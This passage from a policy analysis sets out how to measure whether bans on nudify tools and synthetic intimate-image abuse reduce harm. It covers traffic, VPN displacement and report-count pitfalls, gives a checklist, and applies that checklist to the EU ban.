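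Neither formula measures how much a lost lawful image matters. Many people would give up 32 pictures of invented characters to spare one woman a fake nude, but they might hesitate if a performer relied on the lawful pictures for income. If the ban cut abuse by 40% while the permissive rule increased it, the loss of lawful content would be much easier to justify.

### Data that would fix the inputs

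| Input | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| c, share disrupted | Visits to each site or tool from the country, before and after the law | Misses apps, messaging bots and software on people's own computers |
| d, share that moves | New visits, posts and advertisements on other sites, plus VPN use | One person may appear on several sites |
| k, relative harm | Time until removal, views per image, and victims' accounts of the effects | Hosts that ignore victims rarely publish data |
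| g, growth in users | Accounts and visits for lawful services | Companies hold most of the figures |
| f, fall in the abusive share | Repeated anonymous surveys and samples of requests | People under-report abuse, and one service can't see what its users do elsewhere |
| Lawful content removed | Independent review of a random sample of removed items | Appeals alone miss people who don't bother to appeal |

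Site traffic is the easiest of these to get, but it is incomplete. ISD found its 181 nudify sites through ordinary search engines and expects the full market to be substantially larger. Traffic data also miss people who run open models at home. According to Köver, EU rules make a person who strips the safeguards from such a model responsible for the result as a new system. Enforcing that rule requires someone to notice the change. Only surveys are likely to detect a shift from websites to home computers.

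Advertisements are a useful early sign of a law's effect. ISD found more than 600 identical ads for nudify tools that reached British users on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. If such ads disappeared after a law took effect, that would suggest operators had lost a way to find customers, though they might have moved to another platform or reworded the ads.

Search data give another early sign, but a poor estimate of *d*. *Age verification and public adaptation*, which appears to cover the same search analysis as Lang and colleagues, reports that searches for VPN services rose by 23.6% after age-check laws. In the browsing study, VPNs preserved 30 of the 50 hours that the laws disrupted. Search data can understate VPN use because someone needs to search for a VPN only once and can then use it every day.

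The relative harm of a new site, *k*, is the hardest input to measure. One approach is to multiply an image's daily views by the days it stays online. If a fake drew 500 views a day for ten days on the old site before being deleted, and draws 100 a day for 100 days on the new one, its total rises from 5,000 views to 10,000. *k* is then 2, and closing the old site helps only if more than half of the activity there stops. This measure leaves out who the viewers are, and one view by the victim's employer may do more damage than a thousand by strangers.

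The sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied would probably have very different values of *k*. Website A has no removal procedure. Website B seems to comply with most removal requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. On 4chan, posts vanish within days whether or not anyone complains, although users can save them first. A useful estimate of *k* therefore has to be based on the sites people actually moved to.

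### Why arrests and reports mislead

Arrests depend on how much abuse there is and on how hard the police look for it. Zeng and colleagues had to drop October 2017 from their trafficking data because a national FBI operation that month, rather than a sudden rise in trafficking, pushed recorded cases 6.63 standard deviations above their average.

Report counts can also mislead when awareness changes. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of synthetic NCII in a year and victims report 10% of them, or 100. A new law then cuts the abuse to 800 cases, but publicity about the law doubles the reporting rate to 20%, so the police receive 160 reports. Abuse has fallen by 20% while reports have risen by 60%, and newspapers would probably call the law a failure. Reports can also fall while abuse rises, if victims stop reporting because the police ignore them. South Korea's steep rise in recorded deepfake cases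 after 2023 is hard to interpret for this reason.

The European Commission has opened a complaint tool for AI systems that its AI Office supervises. Complaints about nudify tools start at zero and can only rise, so the first year's count will depend more on publicity than on the amount of abuse.

A survey can separate the two effects if it asks a random sample of people whether someone has made or shared such an image of them, and then whether they reported it. It still misses victims who don't know about the images. Researchers can find some of these victims by searching websites for named people, which doesn't rely on anyone coming forward. Shultz and colleagues could repeat their search for members of the European Parliament using the same 200 sites and method. Only eight members had manipulated images online, so a change to five or eleven might be chance. Twenty-two members had their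 names and portraits or biographies on pages that linked to AI generators, and a change in that number would be a better measure of the ban on tools.

Shultz and colleagues also argue that the EU should measure success by prevention rather than takedowns. A platform that removes twice as many images may have become quicker at removing them, or it may be hosting twice as much abuse. Takedown counts are useful only alongside the number of requests and the time each took.

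### A checklist for judging a regime

1. Record a baseline before the law, covering at least a year. A single month or a single site can mislead. One leading nudify service drew 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its earlier monthly average, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Traffic to ten top sites together had risen by only 4% in six months.
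2. Choose comparison sites or countries that the law doesn't affect, but that would otherwise have followed a similar trend. The "harm before" in the first formula should really be the harm expected without the ban. Where the activity is growing anyway, last year's total is too low.
3. Include offshore sites. A count of American sites alone would have missed most of the sex advertising that moved after Backpage closed.
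4. Record enforcement as it happens, including orders, fines, blocked sites and the firms that withdrew their services. Otherwise nobody can tell a law that failed from one that the authorities hardly tried, which is still the dispute over Northern Ireland.
5. Set a review date, and decide in advance what result would count as failure. Sex advertising returned to near its old level within six months of the 2018 closures, so a review after three months would have made them look more effective than they were.

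Each review should also cover the lawful content that firms removed, since a regime can pass all five checks even if it has driven performers off the internet.

### Applying the checklist to the EU ban

The traffic figures that Mantzarlis published on the ban's first day provide a starting point.

| Check | What exists | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | October 2026: 6.3 million EU visits to ten sites, out of more than 38 million | Monthly figures for the same sites from before July 2026, when EU lawmakers approved the ban |
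| Comparison | About 31.7 million visits from outside the EU | A separate count for Britain, which plans its own ban on tools |
| Offshore sites | Ten leading sites, wherever their operators are | The rest of ISD's list, new sites, apps and messaging bots |
| Enforcement | Information requests to two app stores, Google Search and Meta | A public record of orders and fines in every member state |
| Review date | The ban's start on 2 December 2026 | Readings in spring 2027, October 2027 and October 2028 |

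Suppose that by October 2027 visits from outside the EU have grown by half, from 31.7 million to 47.6 million. If EU visits had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about 9.45 million. If the actual figure is 7 million, EU traffic has risen 11% since the baseline but is 26% below that level. A reporter could describe the 11% rise as a failure or the 26% shortfall as a success.

The 26% is only an estimate of *c*, because some of the missing visitors will have gone elsewhere. If 80% of them did, as in the age-check study, total use in the EU would be about 5% lower than expected, and so would harm if the tools they moved to were no worse. If those tools were 30% more harmful, harm would be about 1% higher than expected.

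VPNs distort the comparison because a German user who connects through an American server is counted in the comparison group instead of the EU total. If 1.5 million of the 47.6 million visits came from Europeans using American servers, the expected EU figure would drop to about 9.15 million and the shortfall to roughly 23%. The error is fairly small here because the EU accounts for a small part of the traffic.

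The choice of sites introduces another bias. The ten sites were chosen because they were the busiest in October 2026, and some probably had unusually high traffic that month. Their traffic may later fall regardless of the law, while newer sites grow unnoticed. Researchers should keep following the original ten, draw up a new top ten at each review, and report both totals. If an operator closes its site worldwide because of the ban, EU and non-EU visits will fall together, and the comparison will not show that the ban worked. Such closures should appear in the enforcement record.

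That record should also list the firms each site relies on. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a site lost a supplier such as Cloudflare and was back within a week, researchers would learn how easily operators can replace that supplier.

The spring reading matters because EU countries have until June 2027 to bring in their own offences for sharing synthetic NCII. A fall in visits by October 2027 could come from the ban on tools, the new offences, or both, and researchers could not tell which from the October figures alone. To help separate the effects, they could compare traffic in countries that pass their offences early with traffic in EU countries where only the ban on tools applies.
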